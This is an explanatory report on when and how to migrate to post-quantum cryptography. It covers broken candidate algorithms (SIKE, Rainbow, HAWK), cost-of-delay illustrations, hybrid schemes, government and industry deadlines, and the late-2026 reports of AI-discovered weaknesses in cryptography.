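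Europol's *Prioritising Post-Quantum Cryptography Migration Activities in Financial Services* applies a similar idea within a single institution. It scores each use of cryptography by its quantum risk and by how long it would take to migrate, using payment terminals and public websites as examples. The furniture shop has both, but it controls little of the cryptography in either. The hosting company and customers' browsers will supply the new algorithms for its website. The owner mainly has to install updates and avoid buying a payment terminal that will still depend on an old root key in 2040.

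## What is lost by preparing too early?

Preparing early has several drawbacks, although the newsletter post *Quantum: start now or wait?*, by someone whose company sells advice on quantum technology, sees "no downside in being early". An organisation that changes its encryption early may adopt an algorithm that somebody later breaks, or pay more than it would have paid three years later. Its engineers also have less time to deal with attacks that are already happening. For organisations with a lot to lose, these drawbacks are usually smaller than the risk of being late, and using old and new encryption together removes much of the danger. The case for waiting is stronger for signatures, where specialists still disagree about whether to combine old and new algorithms.

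### Algorithms that failed late

Post-quantum algorithms have to resist ordinary computers as well as quantum ones, and some have failed to do so after years of review. SIKE was a method for two computers to agree on a secret key, built on a 2011 design called SIDH. In 2022 Castryck and Decru's *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH* showed how to work out SIKE's secret keys on an ordinary computer. On a single processor core, the attack took about ten minutes against the smallest version of SIKE and three and a quarter hours against the largest. NIST, the US standards institute, had moved SIKE into the fourth round of its search for post-quantum standards only weeks earlier, on 5 July, according to a later talk by Castryck and Decru.

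A SIKE secret is a route through a vast network of elliptic curves. Everyone knows where the route starts, and the public key reveals where it ends, but finding a route between the two is hard. To reach the same key, each side must also publish where its route sends two particular points, and the attack uses this extra information. The attacker guesses the first few steps and uses the published points to build a chain of more complicated surfaces. By a theorem from 1997, a correct guess makes the chain end in a pair of separate elliptic curves, which almost never happens after a wrong one. The attacker can therefore check the route a little at a time. If a route had 100 steps with three choices at each, there would be about 5 × 10^47 possible routes, but checking each step separately would take at most 300 tests.

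The theorem used to break SIDH was 14 years older than SIDH. The attack did not break related schemes that don't publish the extra points.

Rainbow, a signature scheme from 2005, had an even longer record. By 2022 it was one of three finalists for NIST's signature standard. In *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop*, Beullens recovered a secret key for the smallest second-round version in an average of 53 hours. Its public key is a set of 64 quadratic equations in 96 unknowns. To sign a message, the owner must find values for the unknowns that produce a particular result, which is easy only for someone who knows a hidden set of inputs that make every equation equal zero. Beullens noticed that a random guess gives 64 much simpler equations, and that about one time in 15 a hidden input satisfies all of them. The simpler equations eliminate two-thirds of the unknowns, and a laptop can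 solve for the rest in about three and a half hours.

Rainbow's designers had enlarged the keys for the final round, which made the attack about 256 times harder. The larger keys would take a year and a half to break on one laptop, or less than a week on a hundred. Beullens also explains that Rainbow had looked secure for 17 years partly because few people were looking for attacks during some of that time. Research on attacks seemed to settle down after 2008 and revived only when Rainbow entered NIST's competition.

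The most recent failure is HAWK, a signature scheme based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. HAWK's public key describes a disguised grid, and a forger has to undo the disguise. Van Gent and Pulles (2025) proved that finding a suitable hidden symmetry of the grid would halve the number of bits of security. In May 2026 NIST advanced HAWK to the third round of a competition for additional signatures but warned about its "relatively novel security assumptions". Cryptographers discussed this warning in *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026).

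By the end of June an AI model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, had found the symmetry. Human experts had already reviewed HAWK for two years. The model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The researcher who guided it was not a lattice specialist. One of the AI agents dismissed the crucial idea as infeasible, but a second kept working on it and persuaded the first.

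Straznickas and Weis (2026), in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, estimate that the attack cuts the work of breaking HAWK-512 from 2^150 operations to 2^108, about four trillion times fewer but still far beyond any computer. The attack broke a smaller version, which the designers had offered as a challenge, in under four hours on one server. The designers withdrew HAWK the day after Anthropic published the attack in July. They said that larger keys would repair it but make it uncompetitive (The Hacker News, 2026). NIST now lists HAWK as withdrawn.

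### What the failures would have cost

None of these schemes became a standard, so the review process worked. But an organisation that relied on one of them early could have ended up worse off than if it had done nothing.

SIKE would have been the worst choice for an organisation replacing its encryption early. Breaking the old encryption would have required a cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC), but anyone who had recorded traffic protected by SIKE alone could have read it with an ordinary computer. No later repair would have protected the recorded traffic.

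Rainbow's users would have faced forged messages, fake web pages and malicious updates, which IBM Research's *Breaking Rainbow takes a weekend on a laptop* lists as dangers of broken signatures. A website could have recovered by changing its keys, once browsers stopped accepting the old ones. A carmaker might have had to replace hardware, because manufacturers usually burn the firmware-checking key into the chip, as Google notes in its threat model for post-quantum cryptography.

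HAWK's users would have lost the least. An attack that takes 2^108 operations is still infeasible, so they would have had time to switch to another scheme, but they would have had to pay for a second migration.

### Size, unfinished protocols and other priorities

Even an algorithm that never fails can be burdensome to adopt. In a talk at the Black Hat Asia security conference, the cryptographer Jean-Philippe Aumasson (2026) compared how many bytes different key exchange methods need. ML-KEM is the main post-quantum standard for key exchange. Otto (2026) explains in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that HQC is a backup based on different mathematics.

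| Bytes sent | Elliptic curve (P-256) | ML-KEM-512 | HQC-128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public key | 64 | 800 | 2,249 |
| Reply | 65 | 768 | 4,481 |
| Total | 129 | 1,568 | 6,730 |

An extra 1,400 bytes hardly matters for a web page, but it may matter for a battery-powered sensor that sends a few bytes at a time. ML-KEM is also about as fast as elliptic curves, while HQC is orders of magnitude slower.

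Signature sizes add up faster because one connection can involve several signatures. A chain of three certificates carries three signatures and three public keys, which take under 400 bytes with elliptic curves and about 11,000 with ML-DSA. Engineers are designing Merkle Tree Certificates to get around this on the web. A certificate authority signs a large batch of certificates once, and each website sends a short proof that its certificate is in the batch. Valsorda thinks this work is far enough along to wait for, but outside the web he would now put the large signatures into formats designed for small ones. An organisation that does so may have to redo the work when a better format arrives. Some functions may not yet have a practical post-quantum version, such as threshold signatures, which several people have to produce jointly.

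Preparing early can also take security staff away from other work. In an opinion piece for CyberScoop, Nolen Johnson accepts that companies that run industrial equipment should include post-quantum cryptography in their plans, but argues that the threats doing damage there today are far more basic and urgent. For example, an attacker doesn't need a quantum computer to take control of a water company's pumps if the pumps still use a factory password. Shaw's study of four software systems supports part of this argument, since adding the quantum risk didn't change the priorities for the banking platform, one of the four.

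In July 2024, the White House estimated that migrating the US government's priority systems to post-quantum cryptography would cost about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035, not counting national security systems. Only part of that cost depends on timing. An agency that replaces a device at the end of its normal life pays little extra for a new algorithm, but one that scraps the device early has to pay for a whole new device.

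False alarms can also damage trust. The Financial Times' *The world should prepare for the looming quantum era* warns that investing too early in quantum technology wastes resources and risks a backlash, like the "AI winters" that followed periods of excessive optimism. It also says that anyone with long-lived secrets should already be changing their encryption, so the warning is mainly for investors, but it could apply to security teams too. A team that tells its board to expect a CRQC by 2030 may find it harder to get more money if none has arrived by 2031. It would be safer to present the budget as insurance and tell the board how likely a CRQC is by that date.

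### When does waiting pay?

A simple illustration with invented figures shows how these costs compare with the risk of being late. Suppose that migrating costs 100 now or 80 in three years, because products improve and some old equipment wears out anyway. Being caught unready costs 2,000. Waiting saves 20, but it also increases the chance of losing 2,000. It pays only if the added chance of being caught is below

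20 ÷ 2,000 = 1%

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Changed assumption | Waiting pays if the added chance of being caught is below |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| Migrating later costs 50 | 2.5% |
| Migrating later costs 95 | 0.25% |
| Migrating later costs 120, because everyone is in a hurry | Waiting never pays |
| Being caught costs 200 | 10% |
| Being caught costs 20,000 | 0.1% |
| Early starters have a 1 in 5 chance of having to migrate again, for another 100 | 2% |
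| Early starters have a 2% chance of losing 2,000 because the new algorithm fails | 3% |

The last two rows assume that anyone who waits will hear about a SIKE-like failure in time to avoid it. Under that assumption, each percentage point of risk from such a failure raises the threshold by one point.

How much risk a delay actually adds depends on the forecast. Take an organisation whose data must stay secret for one year and whose migration takes four. Its old encryption has to hold for five years if it starts now, or eight if it starts in three years. On the curves that Shaw fitted to the Global Risk Institute survey, that delay raises the chance that a CRQC arrives before the old encryption is no longer needed from 8–22% to 19–39%. This increase of 11 to 17 points is above every threshold in the table.

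But a CRQC could exist without anyone using it against this organisation. Early machines will probably be scarce and expensive to run. If the organisation has only a 1 in 20 chance of being a victim, the added risk falls to between 0.5% and 0.8%, and waiting is the better choice on the original figures. Preparing early becomes the better choice once the chance of being a victim passes a threshold somewhere between 6% and 9%. A furniture shop could assume that its chance is below that threshold, but a certificate authority or a large bank could hardly do so.

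Waiting also allows more time to test the new algorithms, and AI may have made each year of testing more informative. If a model can find in 60 hours what experts missed in two years, three more years of testing could reveal more about the new algorithms than the past decade did. This is probably the best modern argument for delay, but it applies equally to the old algorithms, and AI models have already found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use.

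Sometimes people learn nothing useful by waiting. Valsorda delayed post-quantum support in his file-encryption tool, age, until a standards group had settled on a way of combining algorithms. The group took almost two years to choose a label for the method and didn't change the design. Anyone who encrypted a file with age during that time got no protection from a future quantum computer.

### Using old and new encryption together

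Hybrid encryption makes an early start much safer. Two computers carry out one key exchange with elliptic curves and another with ML-KEM, then mix the results into a single key. An attacker has to break both exchanges to find that key. After the 2022 attack on SIKE, anyone who had combined it with elliptic curves in this way would have been no worse off than before adopting it.

Adding the elliptic-curve exchange to ML-KEM-512 for extra protection increases the data sent by only about 8%, from 1,568 bytes to 1,697. Google recommends a hybrid for data in transit. *AI and encryption* (Membrey, 2026) also recommends one, advising businesses to switch now but not to trust the new encryption alone. Membrey works for ExpressVPN, which sells a service with post-quantum encryption, but his advice fits the evidence from SIKE.

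Once a CRQC exists, the elliptic-curve half of a hybrid offers no protection against whoever controls the machine, so security depends entirely on ML-KEM. Software that runs two algorithms also has more places for mistakes. But a hybrid gives users a reason not to wait for more certainty about ML-KEM, since if ML-KEM failed, they would still have the same protection as today. In the illustration, the hybrid removes the 2% risk in the last row and brings the threshold back down to about 1%.

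Crypto-agility reduces the cost of choosing the wrong algorithm. A web server that negotiates an algorithm for each connection can drop a broken one after a software update, as long as its visitors' browsers support another. If agility cut the cost of a second migration from 100 to 10, a 1 in 5 chance of needing one would add only 2 to the expected cost of starting early, and the threshold would be 1.1% instead of 2%. Agility can't help a device with a key burned into its chip. Its designer has to choose an algorithm that will last, and might prefer SLH-DSA. This signature standard is slow, but it relies only on hash functions, which cryptographers have studied for much longer than HAWK's lattice problem.

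### The lattice papers of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published papers about lattices, the mathematics behind both ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Unreleased Claude models had produced a quantum algorithm that in theory solves some of the underlying problems much faster than any known method. Anthropic says the algorithm has no practical effect on current systems, and outside cryptographers agree.

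The new algorithm exploits a shortcut in the standards' design. Describing a general 256-dimensional lattice takes a table of 65,536 numbers. ML-KEM and ML-DSA build their lattices from blocks in which every row is a shifted copy of the first, apart from some sign changes, so each block takes only 256 numbers. This repetition keeps the keys small, but it also helps attackers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a new review group of 21 cryptographers, confirms that the speed-up comes from this kind of structure. Anthropic found no better quantum attack on lattices that lack it.

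A new attack can be faster than an old one on very large problems but slower on those in actual use. Suppose, with invented formulas, that an old attack takes 2^(*n*/2) steps on a block of size *n* and a new one takes 2^(20 × (log₂ *n*)²). At *n* = 256, the old attack takes 2^128 steps and the new one takes 2^1280. The new attack is faster only at much larger sizes, such as *n* = 8,192, where it takes 2^3380 steps and the old one takes 2^4096. The two standards always use blocks of size 256 and reach higher security levels by adding more blocks, so they stay far below the sizes where the new attack would be faster.

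CIRG estimates that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA with the new method. Gidney's attack on RSA-2048 needs fewer than 2^33 Toffoli gates. Anyone who stayed with RSA because of the lattice papers would be choosing an algorithm that has a feasible quantum attack over one that doesn't.

The papers give some support for waiting. Otto reports that Anthropic now has somewhat less long-term confidence in the mathematics behind the two standards, but still counts them among the strongest public-key algorithms available. CIRG expects somebody to improve the attack soon, but can't yet say whether the improvements will matter in practice. It still recommends continuing the transition, because delay would prolong the use of systems that are much easier for a quantum computer to break.

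In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) advises people who already use the new standards to do nothing for now. He thinks a hurried change of keys or algorithms is more likely to expose data than the new attack is. He expects it will take weeks or months to work out what the papers mean for the standards, and he advises people still planning a deployment to watch for guidance.

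### Should signatures be hybrid too?

Valsorda supported hybrids for key exchange but thinks hybrid signatures would waste time that engineers no longer have. A key exchange uses temporary keys that the software throws away, so combining two is easy. A signature key may last for years, and every program that stores, displays or checks it has to be able to interpret the combination. A draft internet standard defines 18 types of combined key, and Valsorda expects engineers to lose time deciding how to handle them. He makes an exception for systems that can already require several signatures, since they could require one of each kind.

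Aumasson also considers hybrids less important for signatures, for a different reason. If someone breaks a signature algorithm, its users can restore security by signing again with another, whereas nobody can make a stolen message secret again. This argument is good for websites, whose owners replace certificates regularly, but weaker for a car or satellite that can't accept a new key.

CIRG encourages hybrids that combine schemes with different mathematical foundations, and makes no exception for signatures. Its statement came nearly eight months after Valsorda's post, which cited two years of growing confidence in structured lattices. But the new attack doesn't directly undermine his position, because it needs a large quantum computer, and anyone with one could also forge the elliptic-curve half of the usual hybrid. That half helps only if someone breaks ML-DSA on an ordinary computer,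 and Anthropic found no better way to do that. CIRG does mention separate recent attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers and need computation that grows slightly more slowly than earlier theory suggested, so the risk isn't zero.

Signing with two post-quantum schemes, such as ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, would also protect against a quantum attack on lattices. But an SLH-DSA signature takes up nearly 8,000 bytes even in its compact form, and is orders of magnitude slower to produce than an ML-DSA signature. A manufacturer that signs a firmware update once a month can easily tolerate this, but for web connections, Valsorda's preference for a single new signature seems right.

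The lattice papers do weaken one of his other recommendations. In April he proposed ML-DSA-44, the smallest version of the standard, because it already had some margin against minor improvements in attacks. CIRG now advises adopters to choose the highest security level that each application can support. Larger keys are a modest burden for a system that can handle them, and engineers can usually choose them without designing anything new.

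### Work that is useful on any date

Some preparation is worth doing whether a CRQC arrives in 2030, in 2050 or never. The obvious first step is an inventory of where an organisation uses cryptography, because making one doesn't commit the organisation to an algorithm. The inventory also helps staff find certificates that are about to expire, or replace an algorithm that an AI model has weakened.

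Hybrid key exchange usually comes next. Even a16z crypto, which warns about the costs and risks of migrating too early, calls for immediate post-quantum encryption of data that needs long-term secrecy. According to Ryan, most web servers and browsers already support ML-KEM, as do Signal and iMessage, so many organisations only have to install updates and check their settings. In 2024, the security blog Educated Guesswork also put key exchange first, for a scenario in which the old algorithms suddenly became weak while few sites had post-quantum signatures.

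Adopting the new algorithms also has a benefit that doesn't depend on quantum computers. Trail of Bits' *Quantum is unimportant to post-quantum* (2024) argues that today's public-key cryptography rests on too few mathematical problems, and that the new algorithms spread the risk. They do so only if people use several of them. ML-KEM and ML-DSA both depend on structured lattices, so an organisation that adopted only those two would again rely on one family of problems. CIRG wants NIST to standardise more varied designs, even if they are less efficient.

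Most signatures can be migrated after key exchange, and some can wait for better formats. Root keys and firmware are the exceptions. A manufacturer choosing the key for a chip this year can't wait three years for the results of lattice research, because by then the chip will be in cars that rely on that key until the 2040s.

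## What deadlines have governments and companies set, and why did they move?

Most official plans for replacing RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography still end in 2035, a date the US government chose in 2022. In 2026 the White House moved the deadlines for its most important civilian systems to 2030 and 2031, and Google and Cloudflare chose 2029, after researchers sharply lowered their estimates of how powerful a quantum computer would need to be to break encryption. In December Anthropic and OpenAI moved their own switch up to the first half of 2027 because AI models had found weaknesses in the mathematics of some current cryptography.

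### How part of the American deadline moved

The 2035 date comes from a memorandum that President Biden signed in May 2022. The law firm Skadden (2026) describes it as an order to migrate sensitive federal systems by that year, but the memorandum only set a goal of removing as much of the quantum risk as was feasible. Even so, in *The Post-Quantum Cryptography Transition*, LaMacchia, Campagna and Gropp (2025) considered the deadline aggressive.

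Fifteen months later, President Trump brought part of it forward. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order of 22 June, gives civilian agencies until the end of 2030 to use post-quantum key exchange and until the end of 2031 to use post-quantum signatures in their most important systems. These are systems that the government has designated "high value", or whose failure would do severe damage.

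Two days later, *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* by Vought (2026), the head of the White House budget office, gave agencies instructions for carrying out the order. Agencies should spend 2026 and 2027 mostly on inventories, run pilots in 2027 and 2028, and then move their priority systems. The remaining systems have until 2035, though that date depends on a risk assessment and on what suppliers can sell by then. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) is therefore wrong that the order moved the federal deadline for completing the transition from 2035 to 2030.

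Vought also tells agencies to consider whether a system's data will still be sensitive in 2030. This accounts for shelf life only roughly. A file from 2027 that must stay secret for three years and one that must stay secret for fifty would both count as sensitive in 2030, although the second is at much greater risk.

The order binds agencies, but only as far as Congress provides the money. It could eventually affect many more organisations through government purchasing. Regulators have until 19 December 2026 to propose a rule requiring certain contractors to meet the post-quantum standards by the end of 2030. No contractor has to comply until that rule is final. A large technology trade group called the order's timelines "appropriately aggressive", according to Cybersecurity Dive.

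The order's two dates don't apply to national security systems, which handle classified information and military operations. The National Security Agency (NSA) sets the rules for those, and Wiley Connect's *Migrating from Traditional Algorithms to Post-Quantum Cryptography* lists three dates. Some systems had to switch to quantum-resistant algorithms by the end of 2025, all new purchases must use them from 2027, and every system must use them by 2035. The government's most sensitive networks have a later final deadline than its important civilian ones, although the purchasing rule takes effect much sooner.

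### NIST closes a gap for elliptic curves

NIST decides which algorithms federal agencies may use. Its final roadmap, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), came out in October, and Vought requires agencies to follow it in their plans. After 2030 NIST will "deprecate" the old algorithms, meaning that anyone who keeps using them accepts a known risk. It will disallow them after 2035 (EconoTimes, *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*, 2026).

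An earlier version of the timetable, which the energy standards body NAESB reproduces for signatures, was more lenient. It deprecated only keys with 112 bits of security, such as RSA-2048. The common 256-bit elliptic curves, which have 128 bits of security, would have kept full approval until 2035. According to Ivezic's *NIST IR 8547 Final* (2026), the final version deprecates RSA and elliptic-curve keys of every size after 2030.

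The change makes sense because the earlier timetable relied on an old ranking that applies only to ordinary computers. It gave elliptic curves five more years of full approval, even though they are the easier target for a quantum computer.

Ivezic adds that NIST has confirmed a way to certify products that use hybrid key exchange. Vought calls hybrids an "intricate and resource-intensive stopgap" but lets agencies use them. Agencies also have until 2 January 2030 to support TLS 1.3, the version of the web's security protocol that post-quantum key exchange depends on. An agency that uses all of that time will have less than a year left to meet the key exchange deadline.

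### Why 2030, and who else has set a date

The executive order mentions the threat from large quantum computers and the recording of encrypted data, both of which were already familiar in 2022. Vought adds that steady progress may produce a CRQC "in the coming decade". The most likely reason for the new dates is the results from early 2026. The Pinnacle design lowered the estimated number of qubits needed to break RSA-2048 to below 100,000, and Google's researchers described an attack on elliptic-curve cryptography that would take minutes. Google set its 2029 target in March, citing progress in hardware, error correction and resource estimates. In April, Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, also chose 2029.

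Other governments published their main dates in 2025, before those results. In March, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised large organisations to find their vulnerable cryptography by 2028, replace it in their highest-priority systems by 2031 and finish by 2035. In June, EU member states agreed on a roadmap that asks each country to begin by the end of 2026 and to protect high-risk uses by the end of 2030. That same month, Canada's cyber agency gave federal departments until the end of 2031 to move high-priority systems and until 2035 to move the rest.

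The European roadmap is only a recommendation. Six months after the roadmap appeared, *Strengthening the EU transition to a quantum-safe world* (Pupillo, Ashworth and colleagues, 2025) said that the EU still lacked a coherent framework like the American one.

For each deadline, the table's last column shows how long the world would have to remain without a CRQC to protect data that must stay secret for ten years. It adds ten years to the deadline because the last message under the old encryption could be sent on that day.

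| Set by | What must be finished, and for whom | Deadline | Binding? | No CRQC before the end of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US presidential memorandum, May 2022 | As much quantum risk as feasible removed from federal systems | 2035 | A goal for agencies | 2045 |
| White House order, June 2026 | Key exchange in priority civilian systems | End of 2030 | Yes, for agencies, if funds allow | 2040 |
| Same order | Signatures in the same systems | End of 2031 | Yes, for agencies, if funds allow | 2031 (signatures have no shelf life) |
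| Same order | Compliance with NIST's standards by certain contractors | End of 2030 | Not until regulators adopt a rule | 2040 |
| Vought, June 2026 | Remaining civilian federal systems | 2035 | Yes, but with room for exceptions | 2045 |
| NSA rules for national security systems | Quantum-resistant algorithms in new purchases | From 1 January 2027 | Yes | – |
| Same rules | All national security systems | 2035 | Yes | 2045 |
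| NIST roadmap, October 2026 | Old algorithms deprecated, then disallowed | After 2030, then after 2035 | For federal agencies | 2045 |
| UK National Cyber Security Centre, March 2025 | Highest priorities, then all systems, in large organisations | 2031, then 2035 | No | 2041, then 2045 |
| EU roadmap, June 2025 | High-risk uses, then as many others as feasible | End of 2030, then 2035 | No | 2040, then 2045 |
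| Canadian roadmap, June 2025 | High-priority federal systems, then the rest | End of 2031, then 2035 | The government expects departments to comply | 2041, then 2045 |
| Google, March 2026 | Its own migration | 2029 | Self-imposed | 2039 |
| Cloudflare, April 2026 | Its own services, including authentication | 2029 | Self-imposed | 2039 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, December 2026 | Their own systems | First half of 2027 | Self-imposed | – (set for another reason) |

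### What the deadlines imply about a CRQC

The dates in the last column would be optimistic as forecasts. The White House's key exchange deadline completely protects ten-year secrets only if no CRQC exists before the end of 2040. The experts in the latest Global Risk Institute survey gave a 51–70% chance of one by about then. National security systems appear more exposed because the United States keeps many classified records secret for 25 years. A message sent under the old encryption in 2035 would stay secret that long only if no CRQC existed before 2060. Some of the most sensitive links may already have other protection, such as secret keys that couriers deliver by hand.

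A deadline depends on how fast people can do the work as well as on when a CRQC is expected, so the White House's dates don't show that it expects no CRQC until the 2040s. Pupillo and colleagues say past changes of security standards took 10 to 15 years, while the June order allows four and a half years for key exchange. Officials who feared a CRQC in 2032 might still have chosen 2030, because an earlier date would have been impossible to meet.

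The dates for signatures are easier to interpret because there is no shelf life to add. Google's target makes sense for a company that wants to be ready for a CRQC in 2030, and the American order makes sense if one might appear in 2032. The 2035 deadline for other federal systems is riskier, because the combined forecast gives about a 30% chance of a CRQC by the end of that year.

The order also sets the deadline for key exchange a year before the one for signatures, while Google now prioritizes authentication. The government's sequence makes sense if a CRQC is still far off. If one could appear around 2030, starting both migrations at once matters more than the one-year gap between their deadlines.

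### How much has actually moved

Post-quantum encryption is much further along on the web than anywhere else. It protects more than half of people's web traffic, but this doesn't mean that half of organisations have migrated. A bank's customers may reach its website over a post-quantum connection while its internal systems, backups and signatures still depend on RSA.

Surveys of organisations are much less encouraging. Pupillo and colleagues cite two surveys, by the EU's cybersecurity agency and the professional association ISACA, in which most European respondents were underprepared and only a small share had begun to invest. Germany, France and the Netherlands have gone furthest, with official guidance and pilot projects. Afifi-Sabet's *How seriously is your business taking the 'Q-Day' threat* (September 2026) still found many businesses unprepared.

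American agencies are mostly at the planning stage. Their migration plans were due on 22 October, and inventories have already turned up old systems that would be too difficult or expensive to convert. Vought wants agencies to replace or retire those first. NIST has until the end of 2027 to complete a pilot migration on some of its own systems.

Afifi-Sabet compares the task with the Millennium Bug, the fear that computers would misread the year 2000 as 1900. Organisations spent about $300 billion on repairs and largely avoided a crisis. Unlike today's security teams, they knew the exact date by which they had to finish. Official deadlines can partly make up for the lack of such a date. A manager may not know when a CRQC will arrive, but can tell the board when a regulator or a large customer will stop accepting RSA.

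### The first week of December 2026

On 2 December the NSA (2026) advised the owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. Besides quantum computing, it gave a new reason: AI companies had told the government about discoveries that affected the security of some cryptography now in use. The agency didn't name the affected algorithms.

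In a calmer second statement that day, the NSA, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House's cyber office jointly wrote that recent AI advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) reported that eight technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, supported a faster transition. Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptography researcher at Florida Atlantic University, told Paoletto that a warning like this from the NSA was "quite rare".

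The technical guidance didn't make clear which algorithms were weak. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the NSA told operators to remove several algorithms that lacked approval for government use, including some that websites commonly use. But an algorithm can lack approval for many reasons, so its inclusion doesn't mean an AI model had found a flaw in it.

Otto quotes Britain's response from Richard Horne, the head of the National Cyber Security Centre, who urged organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to speed up. Horne advised most others to improve their general security and take a measured approach to the migration.

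On 3 December NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards after assessing Anthropic's recent research. It asked organisations to speed up their plans, starting with high-risk systems. Geller (2026) consulted experts that day for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*. They saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but advised businesses to move quickly.

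The privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian (2026) criticized the secrecy on 4 December in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. He complained that the government wouldn't identify the affected encryption and that the experts who could explain it were keeping quiet. He argued that panic is an expensive way to carry out major upgrades, and that officials should brief cryptographers and let them talk.

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that the discoveries were theirs. The mathematical weaknesses had always existed and were unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers of 30 November, which Otto had linked to the NSA's warning.

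OpenAI and Anthropic have withheld their methods and restricted access to the findings, and they are adding safeguards so that their models don't help people develop similar attacks. They plan to migrate their own critical systems before the general 2027 target. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, took the statement as a strong sign that no cryptographic catastrophe was imminent.

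The government may now try to control such research. In an update on 7 December, Soghoian cited a Reuters report that the NSA had already made the companies shut down AI research on cryptography and had proposed rules for future work. He thinks a ban would be unwise and expects it to fail. Anthropic and OpenAI similarly argue that American companies aren't the only ones doing this research and that a slowdown wouldn't stop adversaries from finding the same weaknesses.

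### A second reason for the same change

The discoveries concern mathematics and don't make qubits more reliable or chips easier to link together, so neither they nor the NSA's warning is evidence that a CRQC is any closer. The companies' new target of 2027 also doesn't suggest that they expect a quantum attack in 2028. The unpublished methods could conceivably reduce the computing resources needed for quantum attacks too, but neither company has suggested that.

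The remedy is the same for both threats. Post-quantum cryptography replaces only public-key algorithms, so the weaknesses are presumably in those, though nobody has confirmed this. An organisation that has already made an inventory and begun to install the new standards can follow the same plan faster.

A simple calculation shows how the two risks combine. Take the 30% chance of a CRQC by the end of 2035, and suppose there is also a 10% chance that somebody will break the old encryption on ordinary computers by then. The second figure is invented. If the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them happens is

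1 − (0.7 × 0.9) = 37%

A mathematical attack could also reach more victims than the first CRQCs, which would be scarce. If it ran cheaply on ordinary computers, anyone who learned the method could use it, and a furniture shop could no longer assume it was too unimportant to attack.

This could make it better for a small organisation to start now, even if it was previously right to wait. In the earlier illustration, waiting three years was the better choice if it added less than 1 percentage point to the chance of a loss, and for an unlikely target the quantum risk added only 0.5 to 0.8 points. Suppose there is also a 2% chance that a mathematical attack that is cheap to run appears during those three years, and a 1 in 4 chance that criminals would then use it against this organisation. That adds another 0.5 points, so the total of 1 to 1.3 points reaches or exceeds the threshold.

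### Does "immediately" mean start or finish?

The R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) criticised the NSA's advice on the day it appeared. Mark Dalton, writing for the Washington think tank, pointed out that the headline was urgent but the six steps under it would take months or years. Operators can change some settings at once, but they can't issue new certificates until they have set up the authorities that sign them. He added that any agency that needed this advice to begin an inventory in December 2026 had already ignored the June order and Vought's instructions.

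His main worry was the word "immediate". Managers who take it to mean "begin now" will find money, talk to suppliers and start the inventory, but those who take it to mean "finish now" may install new algorithms on equipment that can't handle them and cause outages.

Dalton also called the added urgency "slightly alarmist", which looks less fair now that Anthropic and OpenAI have confirmed that the weaknesses are real. The NSA knew about a problem it wasn't willing to describe, which explains its tone. But Dalton was right that the disclosure doesn't change the steps or make any of them quicker.

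The supply of approved products also limits the pace. Federal buyers need cryptographic software and hardware that has passed an official security test, and by September only 16 post-quantum implementations had passed. Dalton saw no sign of testing getting faster. The June order gives NIST until 19 December to revise the process, less than two weeks before the NSA's purchasing rule takes effect.

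## Does the history of the personal computer show how early society should prepare?

Governments and companies are replacing encryption, training workers for quantum computing, paying for factories and debating who should have access to the machines. The history of the personal computer suggests that most of this work is premature. That argument is fairly strong for jobs and industry, because nobody knows what people will mainly use quantum computers for. It is weak for encryption, because cryptographers have known since 1994 that quantum computers could break common encryption methods, and they now have replacements.

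### The argument

Suppose a government had set up a commission in 1950 to prepare society for the personal computer. Its members would have seen only huge machines doing calculations for scientists and officials. They might have trained thousands of people to punch cards and written rules for national calculating centres, without thinking of spreadsheets, video games or online shops. Most of their work would have been useless by the 1980s.

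If quantum computers are at a similar stage, preparing society for them now would also be mostly wasted effort. This assumes that useful preparation depends on knowing what form a technology will take and how people will use it, and that nobody can know either decades ahead.

A milder version appears in The New Quantum Era's *Beginner's mind*. The writer imagines someone asking the mathematician John von Neumann in 1948 what computers were for. He would have mentioned weather forecasting, some physics and a colleague's ideas about artificial life. Those were good answers, but they leave out nearly everything that people now do with computers. The writer doesn't conclude that preparation is pointless, only that it is too early to ask for practical uses and that more people should play with the machines. (One of the writer's clients sells creative tools that run on them.)

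The same history can also support the opposite conclusion. The Conversation's *In the future everyone might use quantum computers* (2019) compares quantum computers with the early machines that eventually led to home computers, and predicts that enthusiasts will play with quantum computers at home much sooner than most people realise. In a sense they already could, because IBM had offered free online access since 2016, as Ten Holter, Inglesant and colleagues note in *Bridging the quantum divides* (2022). But they were connecting to a machine in IBM's laboratory, much as people expected to use computers before the personal computer existed.

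### What people foresaw in the 1960s

In the 1960s a computer was too expensive for one person, so engineers developed time-sharing, which let many people use one machine at once through terminals. Time magazine reported that about 400 people were using such a system at MIT, and predicted that computers would become "a sort of public utility".

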